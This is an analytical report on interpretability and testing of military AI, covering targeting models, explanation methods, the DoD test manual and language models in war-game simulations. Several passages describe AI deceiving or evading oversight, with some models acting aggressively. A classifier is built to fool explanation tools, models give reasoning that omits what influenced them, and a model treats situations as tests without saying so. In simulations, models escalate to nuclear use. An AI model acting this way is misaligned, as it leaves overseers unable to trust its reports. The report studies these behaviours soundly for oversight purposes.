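A list of three rules predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. This is weaker evidence than it seems that simple models can match complex ones, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. However, she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did no better at predicting re-offending.

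In one medical case, an opaque model predicted better than a simple interpretable one, but a later interpretable model closed the gap. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They scored each model by the chance that it would assign a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77. The researchers decided against using the network because a readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It had learned this because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved them. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues tried a model that adds up one readable curve per variable, plus a few curves for pairs of variables. It scored about 0.86, slightly better than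 a random forest, a standard opaque method.

The asthma rule is the best reason to prefer an interpretable model even when an opaque one scores equally well. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the flaw. A threat model trained on convoy records might similarly learn that the most dangerous road is safe, because only heavily armoured convoys used it.

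Rudin offers a technical reason why good simple models may be common. Noisy, limited data often allow many different models to score almost equally well, and a large collection of such models probably includes a simple one. She calls the collection a Rashomon set. Finding the simple member can be hard. The algorithm behind the Broward County list searches for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

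If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute for Broward County, but such problems can become intractable as the number of variables grows. Developers also need people who know the subject well enough to choose meaningful variables, and a defence ministry may have few such people.

Readable models can mislead too. *No silver bullet*, a reply to this line of work, argues that someone who reads a decision tree often gets an explanation full of irrelevant conditions. Suppose a tree checks whether a vehicle is near a road, then whether it carries a launch tube, but its output depends only on the launch tube. The path to a nomination still includes the road, although the road made no difference. The paper proposes using software to find the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the output, which takes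 little computing for trees and rule lists. This is a problem of presentation, and it is much easier to fix than an explanation that may be false.

### Measured gaps on images and language

Simple models do badly on images because a single pixel means nothing by itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a linear model that reads raw pixels classifies about 40 per cent of images correctly, while the best deep networks exceed 99 per cent. That gap is too large for any programme to accept in exchange for a readable formula.

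Rudin and her collaborators tried to build some interpretability into the deep network itself. During training, their prototype network selects parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It then compares patches of a new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a label. The comparisons are therefore part of the model's computation, not a later reconstruction of it. In the 2019 paper that introduced the design, its accuracy on photographs of birds was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks. If the comparisons were displayed, an analyst could see, for example, that the network had matched a truck's exhaust pipe to a launch tube. But the network also learns its measure of similarity, so the display would not fully show why it rated the two alike.

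| Task | Interpretable model | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failures, New York | Sparse models | Other algorithms on the same data | At most 1% |
| Credit default | Additive model | Explained black boxes | None found |
| Pneumonia deaths | Additive model with pairs | Random forest | None |
| Bird species in photographs | Prototype network | Ordinary deep networks | Up to 3.5 points |
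| Small photographs, ten classes | Linear model on pixels | Best deep networks | About 60 points |

A small gap in accuracy can matter a great deal when targets are rare. In the example of 10,000 objects and 100 targets, one percentage point of accuracy is 100 extra errors a day. If all the extra errors were false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from 99 to 199 and precision would fall from 49 to 32 per cent. Developers should therefore compare interpretable and opaque models at the false alarm rate the requirement allows, on data with a realistic share of targets.

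Opaque models have the fewest alternatives on language tasks, where their reliability is also hardest to show. No existing interpretable model can summarise 50 intelligence reports or draft a course of action nearly as well as a large language model, so refusing the opaque model means relying on staff officers, search tools and templates. But plans have no countable error rate, so a supplier can't justify the opacity by pointing to measured accuracy.

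### How post-hoc explanations misdescribe a model

When only an opaque model is accurate enough, suppliers often offer to explain it. Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes one such method, Quantitative Input Influence, which measures how much individual variables and combinations of them contributed to a result such as a refused loan. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, an idea from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order.

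Take an invented model that scores the threat from an aircraft.

| What the model receives | Threat score |
|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 0.1 |
| High speed only | 0.3 |
| No transponder signal only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Speed adds 0.2 to the threat score if it is counted first and 0.6 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The missing transponder signal also gets 0.4. An air defender who sees this explanation and then learns that the transponder was working might subtract 0.4 from the score of 0.9 and expect 0.5, but the model would give 0.3. The explanation is arithmetically correct, but it misleads someone who uses it to update the score because it doesn't show how the two signs interact.

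Attribution can also fail because someone has designed the model to defeat it. Popular methods probe a model with slightly altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that recognised these artificial inputs and gave harmless outputs for them, but decided real cases by race. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, often reported innocuous variables as the most important. A supplier would have to do this deliberately, but a ministry that accepts attribution reports as evidence should know that it is possible.

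For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Many methods calculate how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". The map shows where the evidence is, but not how the network used it. In a 2018 experiment, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods still produced almost the same maps, probably because they mainly trace edges. The maps from other methods, including the plain gradient method, did change. A highlighted vehicle on a targeting screen is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised a launcher, unless the supplier has shown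 that the map changes when the model's parameters change.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the output. For example, an explanation might be that the system would not have nominated a truck if it had been parked 200 metres further from a known launch site. This can be accurate about the model but incomplete, because several different changes may reverse the same output and the method may report only one. The truck might also have escaped nomination if it had been painted white, and an officer who sees only the distance could wrongly conclude that the paint was irrelevant.

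Explanations may also fail when a commander most needs them. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on military data science in the Netherlands, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that the explainability of object detectors, including those for target recognition, often degrades when the data shift. Such shifts occur when the unit moves to new terrain or the enemy changes its camouflage, and a detector's test results are also least informative then. Lindelauf and Meerveld want armed forces to settle what level and type of explanation a commander needs in a given operational and legal context.

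### What DARPA's Explainable AI programme found

DARPA's four-year research programme was the largest military attempt to solve these problems. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, dates its formulation to 2015 and its research to 2017–2021. The programme aimed to help end users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes work on more explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective.

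Users in the studies generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. No single method suited every kind of user. Some teams also found that training a model to give explanations made it more accurate, apparently because the explanations provided extra information during training. That contradicts the smooth trade-off in DARPA's original chart, though the researchers did not establish how often accuracy improves in this way.

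These findings give some support for showing explanations in a headquarters, because a commander needs to catch the unusual cases in which the software is wrong. They also suggest that showing an explanation beside each of 194 nominations could do harm. Users might also trust an explained system too much, a separate problem that only trials with those users can measure.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

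A language model can write out its reasoning, but that account may omit something that influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note attributing it to a professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. By analogy, a sentence planted in an intelligence report could change a model's recommended course of action while its written justification discussed only terrain and fuel.

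Those models are now old, but their successors still seem to have the problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore omit more of the computation that produced the answer.

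An alternative is to read the model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model being studied, into a short text. The second tries to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction, and the trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

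Researchers have used the method to find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared in its answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The texts also showed signs that Claude was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its written output.

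But the texts also contain invented details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, the method might name a king who does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such texts usually get the theme right, so the researchers look for claims that recur across neighbouring words. That is sensible for a researcher who has time, but much less helpful to an intelligence officer who must know whether a plan relied on the bridge at one village or the next.

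A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the explanation is true. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can directly check an explanation's accuracy, because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this matters on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When training started from implausible statements, the finished system reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The good results at Anthropic therefore depend partly on sensible starting material, and a high reconstruction score alone should not persuade a military customer that the explanations are true.

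Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that models leave a growing share of their reasoning unwritten, which makes it more urgent for Anthropic's interpretability team to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. The team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, towards safety work that can produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

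In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, investigators could trace failures much more easily. A commander still couldn't follow how the model reached a recommendation, because each one depends on a very large number of neurons at once.

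### London, Wood and the case for accepting opacity

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London holds that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* attributes to Watson and colleagues the stronger view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

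*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable methods in medicine, compares two models that predict cardiac arrest. The interpretable model uses five well-understood variables and catches 75 per cent of cases, while the opaque one uses hundreds of variables and catches 85 per cent. The paper first replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That is a good reason to invest more, but it does not help a patient, or a ship under missile attack, while the gap remains. If the same figures applied to incoming missiles, the opaque model would detect ten more in every hundred. A navy would still need to compare false alarm rates before accepting it, since a model can catch more cases by raising more alarms.

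London's argument applies fairly well to an image detector, because testers can count its errors as doctors count deaths in a trial, but poorly to a campaign plan, whose errors can't be counted this way. Unlike a disease, an enemy will also look for the decoy or paint pattern that defeats a detector, so a detector that was accurate in testing may no longer be accurate a few months later.

One of Rudin's arguments against secret models works poorly in war. Defenders of secrecy say it prevents people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed model leaves little to game, because someone who improves their credit score should also become a better borrower. But an enemy who learns that a targeting rule excludes vehicles near hospitals can park launchers there. Armed forces would therefore have to keep an interpretable targeting model secret from outsiders while letting their own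 staff read it. A captured copy would be easier to exploit than a captured neural network, though an enemy with a copy of the network could still try decoys on it until one worked.

Nathan Wood's 2024 paper *Explainable AI in the military domain* reaches a conclusion close to London's with a different argument. Wood, also a philosopher, argues that many military systems either contain no AI or use AI simple enough to explain easily. He thinks explanations of opaque systems mainly help the people who design and repair them. Users in the field gain more from training with a system to learn when it works and when it fails.

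Much of the technical evidence supports Wood's view. The discovery about the Russian answers helped engineers repair a training set, but would have meant little to someone reading the answers. A pilot needs to know that an altimeter reads wrongly after a change in air pressure, not how its circuits work. Similarly, a watch officer would learn more from the warning "misses half of all launchers under camouflage nets" than from a heat map.

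Wood's argument is weaker for an interpretable model than for an opaque one with an explanation attached. A user of a readable rule can see that it took no account of the aid agency's call, or relied on a sighting from yesterday. Prior training teaches the user how the system usually behaves, so it can't supply this information about a particular recommendation. Besides operating the system, commanders may have to justify an attack to a lawyer beforehand. DARPA's results also suggest that explanations help most in the unusual cases where practice gives the least guidance. These benefits are smaller in an air defence post, where time is short, but a staff with two days to prepare a strike can use them.

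A later paper, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), warns that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The choice of model is an example. Rudin's argument is persuasive for ranking supply convoys from a table of data, and London's is persuasive for recognising vehicles in photographs. Neither argument gives much reason to trust an opaque model's judgement about what an enemy general intends.

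### Mixed designs

A programme can combine both approaches in one system, using an opaque model where only such a model is accurate enough and passing its output to a rule that people can read. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial example, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. Computer-vision models detect and track objects, and the company says users can set their own rules for when the system should notify them.

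In an invented version for targeting, a neural network detects possible launchers and the system nominates one only if all of these conditions hold:

- the network's score for "launcher" is at least 0.9;
- a radar or radio intercept places a military vehicle within 100 metres;
- the newest image is less than ten minutes old;
- no hospital, school or other protected site lies within 500 metres.

People can check this rule and its results without understanding the network. A lawyer can read the rule before the operation and object to the 500-metre distance. After a wrong nomination, an investigator can see which condition was wrongly met, for example because a school was missing from the database. A commander who learns that the intercept came from a civilian radio knows that the second condition fails and that the nomination should be withdrawn.

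The design limits the effects of the opaque network's errors but does not prevent them. If the network mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the system can still nominate the tanker even when every line of the rule works as written. The 0.9 also depends on the network being well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.9 are launchers. Calibration can fail when the unit moves to a region with fewer launchers or different trucks. Testers therefore have to measure the network separately under each set of conditions, as well as the complete system.

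Developers can also divide the recognition task into two steps. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, a network first predicts attributes that people have named, and a simpler model then chooses a label using only those attributes. For a vehicle, the attributes might be tracks, a turret and a launch tube. In the original experiments on knee X-rays and bird photographs, the design was about as accurate as ordinary networks or slightly less accurate. An analyst who sees that the "launch tube" is a ladder can correct that attribute, and the label changes accordingly. However, marking the attributes in the training images is expensive, and the attribute detectors remain opaque.

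For language models, the equivalent is to have the model propose something that ordinary software or a person can check. It can translate an officer's question into a database query, which a trained clerk reads before running it. The figures in the answer come from the database, not the model's memory. The model can also draft a plan, which conventional code rejects if an aircraft lacks the fuel to return. This check does not show whether the plan is wise, so staff officers still have to compare it with their own plans.

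If a readable rule produces a nomination and a language model then summarises it for the commander, the commander ends up reading the output of an opaque model. Palantir says MetaConstellation lets users ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. If a language model generates the answer to "why did this alert appear?", that answer may differ from the rule that triggered the alert. The screen should show the rule and the values that satisfied it, with any generated summary underneath.

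## Testing the model: which data and how many trials

Testers give a neural network examples and count its errors, because nobody can check it by reading it. The count means little if the developer has already seen the examples, if there are too few of them, or if they look unlike the data the system will receive in the field. The Pentagon's test manual has detailed rules on choosing the examples but sets no number of trials. Testers have to calculate that number from the error rate the requirement allows.

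### The four datasets in DoD Manual 5000.101

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational testing, which means trials in realistic conditions of use. It divides a programme's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | The model learns from it |
| Validation | Developers | Checking progress and adjusting settings during development |
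| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do |
| Independent test | Testers only | Measuring how the model is likely to perform in operations |

The independent set must not share any examples with the others. The Department of Defense requires it to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and mix familiar scenes with scenes unlike the training data. It may contain real images, synthetic images, or both.

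Developers never see this set because a model trained on the test images could score perfectly by memorising them. Even a developer who learns only the scores can pass by luck after enough attempts. Suppose a model exactly at the tolerable error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 such models with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Testers therefore need fresh examples for repeated attempts, and the manual calls for the independent set to grow over time.

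Keeping test data secret doesn't guarantee that it is varied. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the training data for tests. Outside testers may get their independent set from that same portion. The model wasn't trained on those images, but they come from the same collection as the ones it was trained on, so if the collection has no images of snow, the test won't have any either.

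Testers use these sets to calculate the model's accuracy, precision and recall, first on its own and then inside the complete system. They must also consider whether compressing the model to fit another computer has changed its performance. Robustness has no single score. The manual calls for trials with unfamiliar and hostile inputs, and suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. The manual gives no scale or method for rating interpretability, so two test organisations could reasonably rate the same model differently.

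Besides generative AI, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department promised an update, but in July 2026 the renamed Department of War's official index, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still listed the 2024 edition with no changes. The 2025 guidebook also leaves most of its treatment of generative AI to future releases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators, a different problem from advising a commander.

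Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose a model handles each harmless object correctly with probability *R*. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without an error is *R*^*n*. Testers want that chance to be small for a model that is only just bad enough to reject. If *C* is the confidence they need, they set *R*^*n* = 1 − *C*, which gives

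*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*).

In the example of 10,000 objects, the false alarm rate had to be about 0.05 per cent for 95 per cent of nominations to be true. That makes *R* 0.9995, and for 95 per cent confidence

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9995) ≈ 5,990.

The model must therefore classify about 5,990 harmless objects without one false alarm. Dividing 3 by the tolerable error rate gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed. The hardest case in the earlier requirement, with an error limit of 0.024 per cent, needs about 12,500.

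"95 per cent confidence" means that a model exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. This is easily misread as a 95 per cent chance that a model that passes is good enough.

The zero-failure test uses the fewest trials, but it often rejects good models. The table shows how often a model with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, five times better than required, would pass if the test allowed some errors.

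| False alarms allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,490 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,590 | 87% |
| 3 | 15,510 | 93% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 5,990 trials, see one false alarm and then extend the test to 9,490, the model gets two chances to pass, and their real confidence drops to about 92 per cent.

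Labelling errors are a practical problem at this level. If the people who prepare the test set mislabel one object in a thousand, about six of the 5,990 labels will be wrong, which is more than the number of false alarms any row allows. A second team should therefore check every apparent false alarm and a sample of the apparent successes.

Testers need far fewer trials to show that the system finds enough targets, because the required rate is less extreme. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 90 per cent of launchers, they need 29 launchers with no misses, or 46 with one miss. However, they may struggle to get images of 29 different enemy launchers, whereas they can easily photograph thousands of harmless trucks.

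### Covering night, snow and decoys

A test result applies to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 5 per cent of the 5,990 objects, about 300, appear in snow. Even if the model makes no errors on them, 300 trials can rule out only false alarm rates above roughly 1 per cent. In the original example, a 1 per cent rate made more than half of the nominations false, so the model could pass the overall test and still be too unreliable to use in snow.

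If each condition must meet the limit separately, the number of trials multiplies.

| Conditions to cover | Error-free trials |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight only | 5,990 |
| Clear daylight, night, snow and decoys, each tested separately | 23,960 |
| All eight combinations of day or night, clear or snow, decoys or none | 47,920 |

Combinations matter because a model may work in snow by day and on clear nights but fail on snowy nights. Even 47,920 trials may be too few if an authority approves the system separately for each combination it passes. A model exactly at the limit in all eight combinations would be approved for at least one of them by luck 34 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires about 10,100 trials per combination, or 81,000 in all. Each further two-way distinction, such as desert or forest, doubles the number of combinations.

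The manual mentions combinatorial testing, a software method for systematically covering interactions between inputs. Testers usually save effort by covering every pair of conditions rather than every full combination. In this example, four well-chosen combinations of the eight include every pair. Testing those four is a good way to discover that snow and decoys together confuse the model, but it can't establish a 0.05 per cent error rate in the four combinations that testers skipped.

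### Independent trials from the conditions of use

A trained image classifier usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The randomness in the formula comes from the testers, who draw objects at random from the population the system will encounter. If they use whatever images are convenient, the result describes only those images.

Repeated images of the same object are nearly as bad. Imagine 6,000 video frames that show 60 trucks, with 100 frames of each. If the model handles one frame of a truck correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

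*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of frames per truck and *ρ* measures how closely the results for the same truck agree. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 6,000 frames are worth about 290 trials. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 60, and a perfect score shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 5 per cent. That is 100 times the limit. Testers should therefore count different vehicles, places and days, not frames.

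An adversary undermines the assumption of random drawing. Suppose one decoy design in 10,000 fools the detector. A test with 5,990 randomly chosen designs has a 55 per cent chance of missing it. An enemy who finds that design can build 500 copies, and the detector may then nominate nearly all of them as targets. The test would have been sound, but it measured how the model handles objects that were not chosen to deceive it.

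Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial in which DARPA engineers trained a system to detect people by having Marines walk around it for six days. The engineers then asked the Marines to approach it undetected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. Testing the system only on walking Marines would have produced an excellent score and missed this failure.

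The manual therefore requires attacks on the AI itself as part of live-fire testing, which examines whether systems survive attack and whether weapons have their intended effect. Testers must try data poisoning (tampering with the data used to develop or test the model), evasion (deceiving the finished model), interrogation (questioning it for information) and extraction (retrieving information from it). A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but testers cannot calculate an error rate from failed attacks, because the enemy may be more inventive than they are. Testers should report what the attackers knew, what they tried and how long they had.

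### Error rates too low to prove by testing

Running several thousand trials is practical for an image detector, but a system that must almost never fail would need far too many. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur only about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take some 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on 1,000 computers.

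Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of building two versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were unrelated, and experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Two detectors trained on similar images could share a weakness too. Proving that their joint failure rate is very low takes as many trials as proving the same rate for a single system.

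Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe after a system runs without failing. An observer who knew almost nothing about the system beforehand should expect about an even chance that it will fail before it completes another run of the same length. In the targeting example, if every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, a model that passed 5,990 trials would have only about a 38 per cent chance of screening the next day's 9,900 harmless objects without a false alarm. That chance may be acceptable for nominations that officers will check, but it is far too low for a system that must never give a false alarm.

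To justify much more confidence, the observer needs strong grounds for it before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, but did not think it could justify enough confidence for the most demanding requirements. The nuclear warning system in the earlier example must average no more than one false alarm in 1,900 years. To show that rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to watch the system for about 5,700 years without a false alarm.

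These limits apply to readable software as well as to neural networks, but some questions about an interpretable model can be answered without statistics. The targeting rule described earlier nominated an object only if it met four conditions, so 16 tests cover every combination of conditions met and not met. A tester can then try values above and below each threshold. The network that supplies the score for "launcher" still needs thousands of trials, and someone still has to check whether the database of schools is complete.

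Mathematical proof can sometimes replace trials for a network too. The guidebook describes a 2010 method for proving that a network's output always stays within set bounds. The method worked only for one simple type of network, and later work had trouble scaling. A proof about bounds also wouldn't establish that a particular grey shape is a launcher.

### How much of the model testers can see

In some systems, according to the Department of Defense, government testers can't query the model by itself, let alone examine its internal structure, and can only test the complete product. They can't feed the model 5,990 chosen images, so they may have to put real vehicles in front of a real sensor or build a simulation. If the map shows a wrong marker, they may not be able to tell whether the classifier, the camera or the software that joins the data caused it. For such cases, the guidebook recommends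 designing tests around the known weaknesses of machine learning, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input, and using simulation to look for the worst cases.

Testers who can send the model inputs and read its outputs can use metamorphic testing, which checks how an output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, they could paste the same image of a truck onto backgrounds of sand, grass and snow. The label should stay the same, and if it doesn't, the background is influencing the model. Testers don't need to know the model's internal workings or even the correct label.

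Access to a model's internals gives testers information that a score can't. The guidebook warns that a model can do well on a small set of test cases by chance, and that people who rely on it need assurance that it makes decisions for the right reasons. It recommends several of the attribution methods whose faults were discussed earlier. Those faults matter less to a tester than to a watch officer, because a tester can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and design a trial to check it.

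*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, reports an experiment that shows how useful such a lead can be. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise the snow. They showed its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning, and 10 said they trusted it. Only 3 did after seeing which parts of the images had driven the predictions.

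### What opacity costs when conditions change

Test results carry over only to conditions similar to those of the test, unless there is another reason to trust the system, such as knowledge of how it works. An engineer who has fired a shell at 10°C and 30°C can estimate its range at 20°C from the chemistry of the propellant and the physics of flight. Neural networks usually have no such theory. The guidebook acknowledges that machine-learning models are poorly understood in theory, and that existing theory has not yet produced practical tools for describing the limits of their performance. A model's accuracy might decline gradually as snow deepens, or it might drop sharply after a light dusting.

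The Maven programme's image recognition has had this problem. Bloomberg reported in 2024, in figures relayed by Nordot, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. Anyone who approved the software based on the 60 per cent figure would have expected it to identify about twice as many tanks in snow as it did.

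The Americans had similar trouble at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Maven, says the early software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, had the models retrained overnight and began to find targets. It isn't clear whether the 30 per cent figure dates from before or after that work.

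This episode gives some support to the case for opaque models, because the team improved the network by collecting the right images, without needing to understand it. A readable rule can also fail in new conditions. But the guidebook notes that every retraining changes performance by an amount that nobody can generally predict, so trials of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. For example, a retrained model may do better in snow but worse in the desert.

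More recent public accounts of Maven give few figures for how well it recognises objects. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of its detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia, which began in 2017. CSIS says the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 and helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but gives no recognition rate. Manson describes an attempt to adapt Maven's models from satellite images to cameras on drones. The resulting software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but it was late and difficult to fit to different drones.

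The main drawback of an opaque model is therefore that it needs new trials when conditions change. These trials are fairly easy when a unit can photograph thousands of harmless vehicles in the new conditions before it relies on the software. They are much harder when the change is an enemy's first use of an unfamiliar decoy, because nobody can collect examples in advance. A tester who knows that a detector responds to engine heat can at least predict that a heated decoy will fool it and an unheated one will not, whereas a tester with an opaque detector has to build both decoys and try them.

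## Testing language models as advisers to commanders

Counting error-free trials requires an answer key, and nobody can write one for a campaign plan. Testers of language models instead check whether a model gives the same advice when someone repeats or rewords the question, how readily it escalates, how often it invents facts, whether it stays within stated limits, and how closely its advice matches that of experts. Because the Pentagon's test manual excludes generative AI, most of the public evidence comes from universities, think tanks and companies.

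None of these measures shows that a plan is good, since a model that always recommended retreat would be perfectly consistent and would never escalate. Testers therefore also need to check that the advice changes when it should. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes one way to do this, by stating a standard of good decision-making and measuring whether a model's choices respond to probabilities and stakes as the standard requires. For example, if the chance that a bridge is mined rises from 5 to 60 per cent, the model should recommend crossing it less often.

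### Escalation in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) started much of the public debate, but it is now dated because it used models from 2023. In each run, one language model made the decisions for eight simulated nations over 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

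The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent (the paper mistakenly gives 256). No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but in the calm world nuclear use made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's.

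The scores exaggerate escalation somewhat. A non-violent escalation counts for 12 points, so a nation that de-escalated five times and escalated non-violently once would still have a positive score. The nuclear results depended heavily on weak or untrained models. The experiment can still support the narrower conclusion that a usually moderate model can make rare, extreme choices, which a handful of trial runs may miss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, which are now outdated too.

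*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported much more alarming results from newer models. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

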